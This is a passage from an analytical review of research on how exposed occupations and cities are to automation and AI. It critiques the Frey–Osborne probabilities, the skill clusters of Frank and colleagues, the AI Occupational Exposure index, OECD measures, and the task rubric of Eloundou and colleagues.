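Replacing Frey and Osborne's probabilities with estimates by Arntz and colleagues weakened the correlation with city size to −0.26 but did not change its sign. This gives some reassurance about the method but little about the probabilities, because both sets of estimates derive from the same 70 hand-labelled occupations.

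Large cities have a slightly lower expected rate of affected jobs than small cities, but far more affected workers. The expected number of affected jobs grows almost in proportion to employment, with an exponent of 0.978, so a city with twice the employment has about 1.97 times as many.

To explain the lower rate, the group sorted occupations into five clusters by their O*NET ratings and measured how each cluster grows with city size:

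number of workers ∝ (city size)^β

If β is 1, the cluster has the same share of jobs in cities of every size. For technical occupations such as mathematicians and chemists, β was 1.39, so doubling a city's size multiplies their number by about 2.6. For managers it was 1.08, and for entertainment and service workers 0.94. The technical exponent ranged from 1.13 to 1.38 in other statistical models, so its size is uncertain, but it was always above 1.

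Hyejin Youn, a co-author of the study, illustrates the point with restaurants in Kellogg Insight's *How Will Automation Affect Different U.S. Cities?* (2018). In a small town, a few people cook, clean and keep the books. In a large city, some restaurant businesses are big enough to employ a marketing team or a specialist lawyer, whose work Youn considered hard to automate. But specialisation can also make work easier to automate, as when an assembly line breaks it into repetitive steps. The relationship between city size and expected job impact was therefore hard to predict.

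### How 230 elements became ten categories

The roughly 230 elements include skills, abilities, knowledge, work activities and work context, along with occupational interests and requirements for education and experience. Frank and colleagues simplified them with K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting items into a fixed number of groups.

They described each element by a list of numbers, namely its correlations with all the other elements across occupations. Stamina and trunk strength have similar lists, because both go with lifting and carrying and neither goes with writing. K-means then works as follows:

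1. It starts with ten provisional centres, each a list of numbers of the same kind.
2. It assigns every element to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average of the elements assigned to it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the assignments stop changing.

Each round reduces, or leaves unchanged, the total squared distance between elements and their centres:

Σ over categories Σ over elements ‖v(s) − c(k)‖²

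where v(s) is the list for element s and c(k) is the centre of its category. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm supplies no names. Frank and colleagues describe their labels as subjective. The clustering also uses no information about machines, so two elements can share a category because the same people need them, even if one is easy to automate and the other hard.

Skill abundance measures how much of a category a city's workforce uses. For a single element, the formula resembles the one for expected job impact, with the element's share of each occupation's profile in place of the probability:

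abundance(m, s) = Σ profile share(j, s) × share(m, j)

Suppose that assisting and caring for others makes up 10 per cent of a nurse's profile, 2 per cent of a cashier's and none of a developer's. Its abundance is then 5.0 per cent in the small invented city (0.40 × 10 + 0.50 × 2) and 2.6 per cent in the large one. A category's abundance is the sum of the abundances of the skills in it.

### Thinking, organising and physical work

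The table below lists the ten categories, with some of the skills in each, from the most negative correlation with expected job impact to the most positive. The correlations come from *The Complexity of the Future of Work* (Frank 2019), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study.

| Skill category | Typical members | Correlation with impact | Correlation with city size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational and analytical | Originality, mathematical reasoning, analysing data, interacting with computers | −0.88 | +0.58 |
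| Management | Managing personnel, scheduling work, programming, science | −0.87 | +0.52 |
| Organisation | Reading comprehension, writing, negotiation, time management | −0.62 | +0.35 |
| Relational and social | Customer service, psychology, fine arts, selling | −0.26 | −0.06 |
| Physical planning and construction | Building, design, engineering, physics | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Basic | Assisting and caring for others, food production, telephone use, public speaking | +0.13 | −0.24 |
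| Control and perceptual | Repairing, operating vehicles, night vision, quality control analysis | +0.45 | −0.14 |
| Emergency response | Dealing with angry people, exposure to disease, consequence of error | +0.46 | −0.32 |
| Physical coordination | Stamina, manual dexterity, static strength, handling objects | +0.83 | −0.52 |
| Harmful workspace management | Walking and running, kneeling, exposure to contaminants, extreme temperatures | +0.90 | −0.54 |

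Analytical and managerial skills are most abundant in cities where expected job impact is low, and physical skills in cities where it is high. Social skills have only a weak negative correlation with expected job impact, although four of Frey and Osborne's nine variables represented social intelligence. The correlation of −0.07 for physical planning and construction is indistinguishable from zero.

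Two other ways of grouping the elements gave similar results. O*NET has its own groups of work activities, and the correlation with impact was −0.86 for mental processes, −0.46 for interacting with others and +0.69 for "work output", which is mostly physical. Frank and colleagues also tried a version of the routine and non-routine categories of Autor, Levy and Murnane:

| Task type | Correlation with impact |
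|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | −0.79 |
| Non-routine interactive | −0.73 |
| Routine cognitive | +0.47 |
| Non-routine manual | +0.64 |
| Routine manual | +0.83 |

On these scores, a city with plenty of non-routine manual work is nearly as exposed as one with plenty of routine manual work, although the older theory predicted that computers would have little effect on non-routine manual work. The scores probably differ from the theory because Frey and Osborne labelled much driving and outdoor work as automatable. Sorting tasks this way also takes some judgement, since quality control analysis appears in both the routine cognitive and the non-routine interactive lists.

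### What the category labels hide

The supplement also reports a correlation for every element separately. The next table gives the most negative and most positive element in each category.

| Skill category | Most negative element | Most positive element |
|---|---|---|
| Computational and analytical | Originality, active learning (−0.70) | Learning strategies (−0.47) |
| Management | Thinking creatively (−0.71) | Economics and accounting (+0.13) |
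| Organisation | Category flexibility, inductive reasoning (−0.70) | Service orientation (+0.21) |
| Relational and social | History and archaeology (−0.66) | Working directly with the public (+0.29) |
| Physical planning and construction | Estimating quantities (−0.58) | Explosive strength (+0.39) |
| Basic | Artistic interests (−0.68) | Second interest high-point (+0.65) |
| Control and perceptual | Visual colour discrimination (−0.41) | Peripheral vision (+0.17) |
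| Emergency response | Near vision (−0.61) | Dealing with unpleasant or angry people (+0.53) |
| Physical coordination | Controlling machines and processes (−0.10) | Stamina, speed of limb movement (+0.60) |
| Harmful workspace management | Wearing specialised protective equipment (−0.20) | Walking and running (+0.67) |

Only the computational and analytical category is consistent throughout. Mathematical reasoning has a correlation of −0.56, in line with the rest of its category. The management category is more misleading. Its strongest elements include thinking creatively, science (−0.68) and programming (−0.63), while those for supervising and staffing range only from −0.33 to +0.06. The category's correlation of −0.87 is therefore weak evidence that supervising people protects a city, because it mostly reflects the work of scientists and programmers.

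The physical categories mix two kinds of work. Stamina, walking and standing (+0.57) correlate with high impact, but elements that involve precision or machinery, such as control precision (−0.03) and finger dexterity (−0.16), have correlations near or below zero. Warehouse workers and laboratory technicians both use their hands and bodies, but technicians are more common in cities with low impact scores.

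The basic category oddly includes "second interest high-point", a code from O*NET's interest ratings in which 1 stands for realistic interests, 2 for investigative, and so on up to 6 for conventional. A higher code does not mean more of anything, so its correlation with impact has no useful interpretation. The code for an occupation's first interest has the strongest correlation with city size of any element in the table (−0.89), which shows how easily a large coefficient can come from a meaningless number.

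Control and perceptual skills are the category that conflicts most with its members. The category's correlation with impact is +0.45, but quality control analysis has −0.36, repairing electronic equipment −0.35 and troubleshooting −0.27. Of the 23 members, 16 have negative correlations, and none is above +0.17. If both sets of figures measured the same thing, members that are abundant in the same cities could hardly produce a category correlation of +0.45.

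The category and element figures probably differ because the category figures appear to use shares of a profile, whereas the group describes the element figures as sums of raw importance across a city's jobs. As the comparison of quantitative analysts and farmers showed, a share also depends on how much else the job requires. Physical and mechanical elements can therefore make up a large share of an undemanding job's profile even if a technical job has higher ratings for them.

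The routine manual group supports this explanation. Its correlation is +0.83, but the correlations for its four members (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, arm-hand steadiness and wrist-finger speed) range from −0.16 to +0.16. The description of the element figures also doesn't mention weighting by employment, so they may partly reflect which occupations exist in a city rather than how many people work in them. The element figures show how mixed a category is, but a negative figure for quality control does not show that the positive figure for its category is wrong.

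### Scores and skills from the same ratings

Correlations as strong as 0.90 are unusual in data about cities. They occur here because the same O*NET ratings enter both sides of the correlation. The nine O*NET elements behind Frey and Osborne's probabilities are also among those that Frank and colleagues clustered. These nine elements are spread over six categories.

| Element | Skill category | From low-risk to high-risk occupations, its rating | Correlation with impact across cities |
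|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | Computational and analytical | Falls | −0.70 |
| Fine arts | Relational and social | Falls | −0.61 |
| Persuasion | Organisation | Falls | −0.23 |
| Negotiation | Organisation | Falls | −0.12 |
| Social perceptiveness | Organisation | Falls | −0.10 |
| Assisting and caring for others | Basic | Falls | +0.38 |
| Cramped work space | Harmful workspace management | Rises | +0.12 |
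| Manual dexterity | Physical coordination | Rises | +0.16 |
| Finger dexterity | Harmful workspace management | Rises slightly | −0.16 |

Originality lowers an occupation's probability of computerisation, so a city with many occupations that require originality has a low expected job impact. High originality and low expected job impact are therefore nearly the same fact about a city, and they would correlate just as strongly if no machine had ever replaced a worker.

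Leaving the nine elements out of the categories would not solve the problem. Mathematical reasoning is not one of the nine, but occupations that need it usually need originality too, so it shows much of originality's correlation. K-means strengthens this effect because it groups elements that occur in the same jobs. The category correlations therefore mostly describe which skills accompany the nine that Frey and Osborne chose. The only input from outside O*NET's ratings and the employment data is the set of 70 labels, which were judgements about machines rather than observations of them.

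The element table includes a rough check that doesn't depend on those judgements: "degree of automation", the rating by workers that Sampson used. Its correlation with expected job impact is −0.07, so jobs in cities with high scores were not noticeably more automated already. This doesn't support the scores, but it doesn't refute them either, because they concern what machines could do in future.

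This objection applies less to the relationship with city size, because city size is not an O*NET rating. The jobs that Frey and Osborne considered automatable do make up a larger share of employment in small cities, but the city data don't show whether those jobs are in fact the automatable ones.

### Inference from cities to occupations

A correlation across cities need not hold across occupations, and can have the opposite sign. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming that it must hold the ecological fallacy. Assisting and caring for others is the clearest example. Frey and Osborne expected it to be a barrier to automation, and low-risk occupations do have higher ratings for it than high-risk ones, but its correlation with expected job impact across cities is +0.38.

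The two invented cities show how this can happen. Nurses do the most caring and have the lowest probability of computerisation, and the correlation between caring and probability across the three occupations is −0.36. But caring is about twice as abundant in the small city, which has the higher expected job impact because half its workers are cashiers and its nurses don't lower the score enough to offset them.

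Something similar probably happens in real cities. Caring has a correlation of −0.78 with city size, so it is most prominent in small cities, which also have more cashiers and fewer software developers. The unclear weighting of the element figures may also contribute to the reversal. Caring still counts as protective in the score, so the +0.38 does not mean that caring work is easy to automate.

Finger dexterity shows the opposite reversal. Its rating is slightly higher in high-risk occupations, but its correlation with expected job impact across cities is negative, perhaps because large cities have more technicians and other skilled workers who use instruments. Both reversals are a reason to study which skills go with exposure using data on occupations. City data are better suited to questions about places, such as where a government should expect demand for retraining.

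### Specialisation and the share of variance explained

The other main result concerns specialisation. Frank and colleagues measured it with normalised Shannon entropy, which describes how evenly a city's skill use is spread:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s) / log N

Here p(s) is the abundance of element s and N is the number of elements. H is 1 if all elements are equally abundant and falls as a few make up more of the total. With two elements, a 90 to 10 split gives about 0.47. The group calculated a similar entropy for the distribution of workers over occupations. A third measure, Theil entropy, compares the specialisation of individual jobs with that of the city as a whole.

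They then used regressions to predict expected job impact. The general measures in the table are city size, median household income, the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, output per head and the number of different occupations. The regressions cover 302 of the 380 cities.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Job entropy alone | 4% |
| Skill entropy alone | 20% |
| General measures | 53% |
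| General measures and skill entropy | 60% |
| General measures and all three specialisation measures | 66% |

To check that the extra predictors were not just fitting noise, the researchers ran 1,000 trials, each time fitting the models to a random half of the cities and testing them on the other half. The full model explained about 10 percentage points more of the variance than the general measures did, so the improvement is real. However, the models predict the expected job impact score, not observed automation. Explaining 66 per cent of the variance in that score shows that income, education and specialisation are good guides to a city's mix of jobs.

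The coefficients are harder to interpret than the fit because city size, specialisation and the number of occupations are so closely related that the regression cannot separate their effects reliably. With only the general measures in the model, city size has a small positive coefficient, so larger cities score slightly higher than smaller ones with the same income, education, output and range of occupations. In the full model, the coefficient is negative.

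Partly for this reason, Frank and colleagues warn against taking the results as "conclusive evidence" that specialisation causes lower impact. They also caution that a high score does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent more time advising customers. Kellogg Insight left out this caveat when it reported that 73 per cent of the workforce in Mayagüez "is likely to be automated".

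The study goes beyond its own warning in places. It suggests that small cities could use the list of protective skills to choose new industries and design retraining. If a small city attracts a software company, the city's score falls automatically because jobs with a low probability of automation make up a larger share of its employment. The score leaves out local demand, which affects whether a retrained cashier would earn more or keep a job longer. The study also calls its estimates an upper bound on unemployment caused by technology, but this is true only if the probabilities are not too low.

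### Random errors and systematic ones

Frank and colleagues tested how far the city-size result depends on the exact probabilities. They added a random error to each occupation's probability and recalculated every city's score, repeating this 500 times for each size of error. The correlation with city size changed only once errors reached about 0.15 in either direction, and was still clearly negative at 0.5. They also deleted occupations at random, and the correlation stayed negative in every trial until they had removed half of all occupations.

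These tests answer the objection that Frey and Osborne might have been wrong about many individual jobs in unrelated ways. Such errors, like a probability that is too high for cashiers and one that is too low for receptionists, largely cancel out when the formula averages over hundreds of occupations. Random noise can't reproduce errors that all go in the same direction for one kind of work, and those errors don't cancel out. For example, if the labels underestimated what machines could do in every analytical occupation, every city with many analysts would score too low.

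In the invented cities, raising developers' probability of automation from 0.05 to 0.80 and leaving everything else alone increases the small city's expected job impact from 0.484 to 0.559 and the large city's from 0.312 to 0.687. The large city becomes the more exposed of the two, although its mix of jobs has not changed. Youn allowed for this kind of change in 2018, saying that if computers became "really generalized machines, it will be a different story". Language models are such a change because they do best at reading, writing and programming.

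## Scoring abilities and skills one by one

When Frey and Osborne labelled accountants as automatable, they judged the whole occupation, and the label does not show which parts of the work they thought a computer could do. Other researchers judge the elements first. They rate how well a technology can handle each ability or skill, such as written comprehension or static strength, and then average the ratings over an occupation's profile:

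score(k) = Σ weight(j, k) × rating(j) / Σ weight(j, k)

Here rating(j) is the technology's rating on element j, weight(j, k) is how much occupation k depends on that element, and both sums run over all the elements. If machines get better at reading, a researcher can raise one rating and recalculate every occupation without relabelling any jobs. This method assumes that skills can be separated, so reading enters the sum in the same way whether a job combines it with lifting, persuasion or neither.

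### The AI Occupational Exposure index

Felten, Raj and Seamans used this approach to score 774 American occupations in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021). They had first tried it in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018), which examined the effects of AI between 2010 and 2015, while the 2021 index concerns future effects.

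They began with ten AI applications whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been tracking: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and instrumental music recognition. The list excludes robotics and has no entry for writing computer code.

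A matrix gives a number from 0 to 1 for how closely each application is related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, based on answers from gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Green (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter of the OECD's yearly employment report, describes an earlier version. For each application, 200 workers said whether it could be used for a given ability (image recognition for near vision, for example), and the entry was the share who said yes. On that basis, 0.8 means that four in five respondents saw a connection, not that AI can do 80 per cent of the work.

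Adding up the ten entries gives the exposure of ability j:

A(j) = Σ x(i, j)

where x(i, j) is the entry for application i and ability j. If every entry were 0.5, the ability's exposure would be 5. The index for occupation k is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

index(k) = Σ A(j) × L(j, k) × I(j, k) / Σ L(j, k) × I(j, k)

L is the level rating and I is the importance rating, each divided by the highest value on its scale. Felten and colleagues call the level rating "prevalence", although it does not measure how often a worker uses the ability. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 out of 5 and a level of 4.88 out of 7, which gives a weight of 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.63. Static strength has a level of 0, so its weight is also 0.

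The last step rescales the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A negative score means only that an occupation is less exposed than average.

### A small calculation

The next table applies the formula to an invented theorist and an invented surgeon, using three abilities. The exposures and weights are invented too.

| Ability | Exposure | Theorist: weight | Product | Surgeon: weight | Product |
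|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive reasoning | 6 | 0.72 | 4.32 | 0.72 | 4.32 |
| Near vision | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| Manual dexterity | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| **Total** | | **1.02** | **5.52** | **1.98** | **7.92** |
| **Index (product ÷ weight)** | | | **5.41** | | **4.00** |

The surgeon reasons as much as the theorist and has the larger total, but gets the lower index because the division spreads that total over more abilities. The same happens with the real ratings. Surgeons had the third-highest total of all occupations and physicists the fourth, but after the division surgeons ranked 387th and physicists 61st.

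Felten and colleagues divide each occupation's score by the total weight of its abilities, because occupations that use many abilities would otherwise score high for that reason alone. The result describes the mix of abilities in a job, much like the profile shares of the quantitative analysts and farmers. It is a poorer guide to how much a worker could use AI, since a surgeon's need for dexterity lowers the score but doesn't make software less helpful with a diagnosis.

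### Accountants at the top, roofers at the bottom

| Rank | Most exposed | Rank from bottom | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genetic counsellors | 1 | Dancers |
| 2 | Financial examiners | 2 | Fitness trainers |
| 3 | Actuaries | 3 | Painters' and plasterers' helpers |
| 4 | Purchasing agents | 4 | Reinforcing iron workers |
| 5 | Budget analysts | 5 | Textile and garment pressers |
| 6 | Judges and magistrates | 6 | Bricklayers' and tile setters' helpers |
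| 7 | Procurement clerks | 7 | Dining room attendants |
| 8 | Accountants and auditors | 8 | Fence erectors |
| 9 | Mathematicians | 9 | Roofers' helpers |
| 10 | Judicial law clerks | 10 | Slaughterers and meat packers |

Mathematicians, whom Frey and Osborne considered very hard to automate, are ninth from the top. The geography changes too. Frank and colleagues found the lowest expected job impact in San Jose and other cities rich in analytical work, but Felten and colleagues found high AI exposure in the San Francisco Bay Area and along the coast from Boston to Washington, with lower exposure in most rural counties. The two studies measure different things, so both findings could be right, but a government that used one to decide where to fund retraining would choose the wrong places by the other's measure.

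Cognitive abilities account for most of the exposure ranking, followed by sensory abilities, with physical abilities last. Surgeons and slaughterers both need steady, dexterous hands, but surgeons are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterers at the 2nd, because surgeons also need deductive reasoning and other cognitive abilities.

Small differences in the ratings can greatly change an office job's exposure ranking. Accountants are at the 99th percentile and mathematical technicians at the 68th, although cognitive abilities make up 80 per cent of both profiles. Felten and colleagues attribute the gap to the remaining 20 per cent, which is mostly sensory for accountants and about half physical or psychomotor (involving controlled movement) for technicians. Sensory abilities therefore make up about 18 per cent of the accountants' whole profile and 11 per cent of the technicians', and a difference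 of under 8 percentage points is weak grounds for ranking one kind of desk work far above another.

The index also barely distinguishes one kind of AI from another. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, recalculated it with a weight of 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine applications. Telemarketers moved to the top, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history, but the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. In 2021 the group had found such stability reassuring because it meant the choice of applications hardly mattered. It is also a weakness, because if scores hardly change when chess, image recognition and music recognition are dropped, the survey respondents probably linked anything called AI to thinking.

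Felten and colleagues found that respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering, gave a similar matrix. This shows that the opinions were widely shared around 2020, but not that they were correct. The division into separate applications is also out of date, since a single chatbot can now read, translate, describe pictures and write code.

### Why the index doesn't separate replacing from helping

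The group chose the word "exposure" to avoid taking a position on whether AI would replace workers or assist them. The method could not have distinguished the two anyway. A respondent who thinks that language modelling can be used for written expression will say yes whether the software drafts letters for a clerk to correct or sends them without a clerk, and both cases add the same amount to the sum. The formula also does not account for whether the machine is better or cheaper than the worker.

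Software could help telemarketers by listening to their calls and suggesting replies, or it could make the calls itself. Felten and colleagues mention both possibilities but do not choose between them.

Occupations with higher scores had more job advertisements asking for AI skills, which is useful evidence that the index identifies places where employers adopt AI. But an employer who advertises for such skills wants to hire somebody, so the advertisements provide little evidence about replacement.

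### The OECD's survey of AI experts

In *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, Lassébie and Quintini (2022) surveyed AI experts for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. They asked how far technology, including both robots and software, could automate about 100 skills and abilities, then used O*NET to connect the answers to occupations. Experts from several fields of AI research helped develop the survey as well as completing it.

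Physical work ranks differently when a measure includes robots. Job Market Monitor's *AI in the workplace* (2023), which reproduces the OECD's findings, lists manual and fine psychomotor abilities among the skills that technology can increasingly replicate, along with expression, comprehension, planning and advising. Dexterity therefore counts as automatable here, although it adds little to a score on the AI Occupational Exposure index and Frey and Osborne treated it as a bottleneck variable. The experts and the gig workers agree much more closely about language than about dexterity.

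Capgemini's *AI and work*, citing Lassébie and Quintini, lists complex problem-solving, high-level management and social interaction among the skills that technology could not yet automate. AI has since proved open conjectures in mathematics, so complex problem-solving now belongs on that list only with qualification. The case for keeping social interaction there is stronger, at least where it depends on meeting in person.

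The survey's headline figure is the share of jobs in the occupations at highest risk of automation. It was 27 per cent across OECD countries in the 2023 employment report, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and about 28 per cent in the OECD's *AI and work*. Even in these occupations, only 18 to 27 per cent of the required skills and abilities are highly automatable. Lassébie and Quintini therefore expect the jobs to change and the workers to need retraining, but do not expect the jobs to disappear. Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent referred to occupations that machines could probably take over completely, so the lower OECD figure does not mean that experts had become less worried.

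The exact cut-off is unclear. RTÉ gives it as more than 25 of the 100 skills and abilities, but a job that met that cut-off would have more than 25 per cent of its required skills on the automatable list, which doesn't fit a range starting at 18.

Lassébie and Quintini found that workers in the highest-risk occupations were mostly low-skilled, young and male, whereas the AI Occupational Exposure index ranks judges and actuaries near the top. They agree that AI can now automate several high-level cognitive skills, but they place highly skilled occupations at lower risk because those occupations also need skills that remained bottlenecks to automation. Their result therefore depends heavily on the bottleneck ratings, which recent progress has weakened most.

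### Physical work in Europe

Josten and Lordan (2022), in *Automation and the changing nature of work*, started with jobs labelled by how automatable they were and worked back to the elements. In earlier research, they had taken 216 occupations that other economists considered safe from automation. They searched Google's patent database for each occupation's name together with "robot", "automation" or "artificial intelligence", and then searched the news. If they found many patents and reports, they labelled the occupation as wholly or partly automatable. By this measure, automatable jobs made up 21 per cent of employment in Finland, 41 per cent in the United Kingdom and 57 per cent in Greece.

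They then matched the labels to O*NET ratings and to 2.7 million survey records from 25 European countries, covering 2013 to 2016. They used lasso regression, which shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero. A positive coefficient means an ability is associated with automatable jobs, after accounting for the other abilities in the model.

| Ability | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Speed of closure (making sense of scattered information) | +5.16 |
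| Oral expression | +4.38 |
| Finger dexterity | +2.17 |
| Originality | 0 |
| Manual dexterity | 0 |
| Speech recognition | −2.10 |
| Arm-hand steadiness | −3.59 |
| Deductive reasoning | −4.90 |

Josten and Lordan attribute the signs to whether an action is repeatable or follows a logic that a programmer could encode. That doesn't clearly explain why finger dexterity and arm-hand steadiness have opposite signs, since the same workers tend to need both. Overlap between the predictors is a more likely cause, as it was when Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's nine variables.

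The abilities explain 97 per cent of the variation in the labels, but dozens of abilities can closely fit so few separate judgements by chance. Everyone in an occupation has the same label and ratings, so the 2.7 million records contain at most 216 separate judgements.

Some of the results are also out of date. Josten and Lordan thought machines were unlikely to take over understanding speech, because it is hard to predict what a person will say, and that human operators would still handle complaints to a bank. Software now follows open-ended spoken conversation. Deductive reasoning had nearly the most negative coefficient, but current AI systems do it well.

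Another difficulty is that the ratings describe American jobs but are applied to European ones. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) argues that an occupation's tasks vary substantially between countries, depending on each country's technology, workers' skills and place in global supply chains. Green cites tests in which ratings from one country largely held in others. The problem is probably smaller among rich countries than between rich and poor ones.

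### Thinking, people and physical work in combination

Josten and Lordan condensed O*NET's work activities and work context into three factors. "Brains" stands for abstract thinking, "people" for dealing with others, and "brawn" for physical work with objects. They also included interactions, which are products of two factors, to measure whether the effect of one factor depends on the other.

| Factor | Effect on being labelled automatable |
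|---|---|
| People | +0.009 |
| Brains | −0.070 |
| Brawn | +0.032 |
| People × brains | −0.002 |
| People × brawn | +0.003 |
| Brains × brawn | 0.000 |

One more unit of brawn raises the chance of an automatable label by 3.2 percentage points, and one more unit of brains lowers it by 7. Josten and Lordan conclude that physical jobs are the most likely to be automated "unless they involve interaction with 'brains' and/or 'people'". If this were right, the interactions with brawn would be clearly negative. In the table, the full effect of one more unit of brawn is:

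0.032 + 0.003 × people + 0.000 × brains

In these figures, dealing with people makes physical work very slightly more automatable. Thinking lowers the risk by the same 7 points in any job, physical or not, so it doesn't change the effect of physical work on risk.

Results for single countries give the claim a little more support. The interaction between people and brawn was negative in ten countries, including France and the United Kingdom. The interaction between brains and brawn was negative in most countries, but all of these interactions were small. The labels were the same in every country, so these differences reflect each country's mix of jobs, such as how many people work in cleaning and care.

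### What adding up assumes

Josten and Lordan's figures are weak evidence of interaction, but the idea matters for every score that adds skills up one at a time. Two hypothetical jobs, each made up equally of a skill that machines handle well (0.9) and one that they handle badly (0.1), would both score 0.5. In the first, a clerk drafts letters in the morning and handles fragile exhibits in the afternoon. An employer could give the drafting to a machine and keep the clerk for half the hours. In the second, a care worker lifts a frightened patient while talking to calm him down. A machine that can only lift may reduce the physical strain on the care worker, but it wouldn't save any hours because somebody still has to be there to talk.

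An average also lets high ratings offset low ones. Four equally weighted skills rated 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.7. Under the rule Frey and Osborne used for their labels, where a single task that couldn't be automated made the whole job a 0, the lowest rating would determine the result. The average is the better measure if employers can divide up the work; otherwise, the lowest rating is. O*NET rates abilities separately, so its ratings don't directly show whether the work can be divided.

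Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that combinations of skills and abilities matter. First, Frey and Osborne's flexible classifier, which could account for combinations, reproduced their labels better than logistic regression, which adds ratings up, though some of the improvement may come from nonlinear relationships with single ratings. Second, Stephany and Teutloff (2023), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, studied 962 skills on an online freelancing platform and found that a skill's value depends on the other skills a worker can combine it with. Logo design, for example, is worth more to an illustrator than to a translator of Korean. If AI took over illustration, the value of the illustrator's logo design skill would probably change too, and skill-by-skill ratings could not predict in which direction. The freelancing evidence is limited, however, because freelance projects are easier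 to divide than most jobs and wage premiums do not measure automation.

### A score that its makers call "NOT predictive"

The LMI Institute, an American labour market information organisation, publishes a simpler score for education and employment officials. *The Role of Occupational Automation Exposure Scores* bases the score on sixteen O*NET abilities, work activities and work context items, grouped into five categories. Analytical and interpersonal work count as protection, while routine cognitive, routine manual and non-routine manual work count as exposure. The institute subtracts the three exposure scores from the two protection scores and divides the range of results into ten equal intervals, from 1 (least exposed) to 10 (most exposed).

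Subway operators, mail carriers and fallers (workers who cut down trees) all score 10 on the LMI Institute's measure. Fallers are also among the 20 least exposed occupations on the AI Occupational Exposure index. Both results depend on which technology is considered, since machinery can fell trees but the job needs little of what chatbots do. But the LMI Institute presents its score as covering artificial intelligence as well as robotics, and its formula, in which analytical work always lowers exposure, no longer suits AI.

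The LMI Institute states on its results page that the score "is NOT predictive" and gives much the same reasons as Frey and Osborne did, such as cost and regulation. The warning is sensible, but it fits poorly with the institute's reason for choosing the sixteen elements, which is that they are statistically associated with changes in employment caused by automation. An association in past data would be some basis for prediction if the technology stayed the same.

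### Measuring the gap between AI and a job

The OECD has since moved from asking whether AI can perform a skill to measuring how much of it AI can perform. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares current AI with the requirements of each occupation in nine cognitive, social and physical domains. A low value on the resulting AI Capability Gap index means that AI is close to what the job needs. In groundwork the OECD described in 2025, analysts match descriptions of successive capability levels to O*NET's account of an occupation or of single tasks within it.

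Current AI comes closest to meeting the demands of routine information processing, administrative work and tasks with explicit rules. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* names office and administrative support as the closest group of occupations. AI is furthest from meeting the demands of work that needs contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility. The OECD also separates kinds of exposure that a single average would merge. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* points out that a data entry keyer and a warehouse operative may both be highly exposed, one to language software and the other to robots, and would need different retraining.

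Measuring a gap also reverses the effect of a high rating for level. In the AI Occupational Exposure index, level is part of the weight, so a job that demands more deductive reasoning scores as more exposed, because reasoning is an exposed ability. In the newer index, a more demanding job scores as less exposed because it is further from what AI can do. Judges rank sixth of 774 occupations on the older index, but much of their work consists of the judgement and responsibility that the OECD places furthest from AI.

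The newer treatment is more realistic as long as the capability ratings are current. It stops counting a demanding job as protected once AI reaches the required level, whereas the older index would not change. The OECD intends the measure to inform decisions over the next five to ten years and designed it to be updated. Capability ratings from 2025 already need revision for mathematics and programming, where AI has improved quickly, though probably less for physical work.

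## Which O*NET skills go with exposure to language models

The AI Occupational Exposure index starts from abilities and builds up to a score for each job. Most studies of language models instead rate an occupation's tasks one at a time, average the ratings, and then identify the O*NET skills that the exposed jobs share. Computational and analytical skills were characteristic of the American cities with the lowest expected job impact. With language models the pattern reverses, and reading, writing and programming are associated with high exposure. How well skills predict exposure depends on how much time a model has to save before a task counts as exposed, and on who or what estimates the exposure.

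### A rubric for tasks

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. They converted the three possible answers into numbers in three ways.

| Label | Could a model halve the time? | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | Yes, with a chatbot such as ChatGPT alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
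| E2 | Only with extra software built around the model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks. If two of a job's ten equally weighted tasks are E1 and four are E2, then α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and ζ is 0.6. Across all occupations, human raters' scores averaged 0.14 for α, 0.30 for β and 0.46 for ζ. Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with more than half exposed.

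The weight of 0.5 is a convention. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used seven newer models to rate the same kind of tasks and found that most of the disagreement with the 2023 scores came from E2 tasks. They argue that no data can settle the choice of how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet.

The human raters knew language models well but mostly did not know which occupation they were rating. They labelled general work activities, such as "execute sales or other financial transactions", which a casino cashier does in person and an online merchant does entirely by computer. GPT-4 also rated every task, with the occupation attached. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on whether a chatbot alone was enough (the E1 label) for 81 per cent of tasks. Each gave that label to about 15 per cent of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75 per cent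 of the time if they had assigned it at random. The correlation between their E1 labels was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.59 for β.

### The 2023 regression

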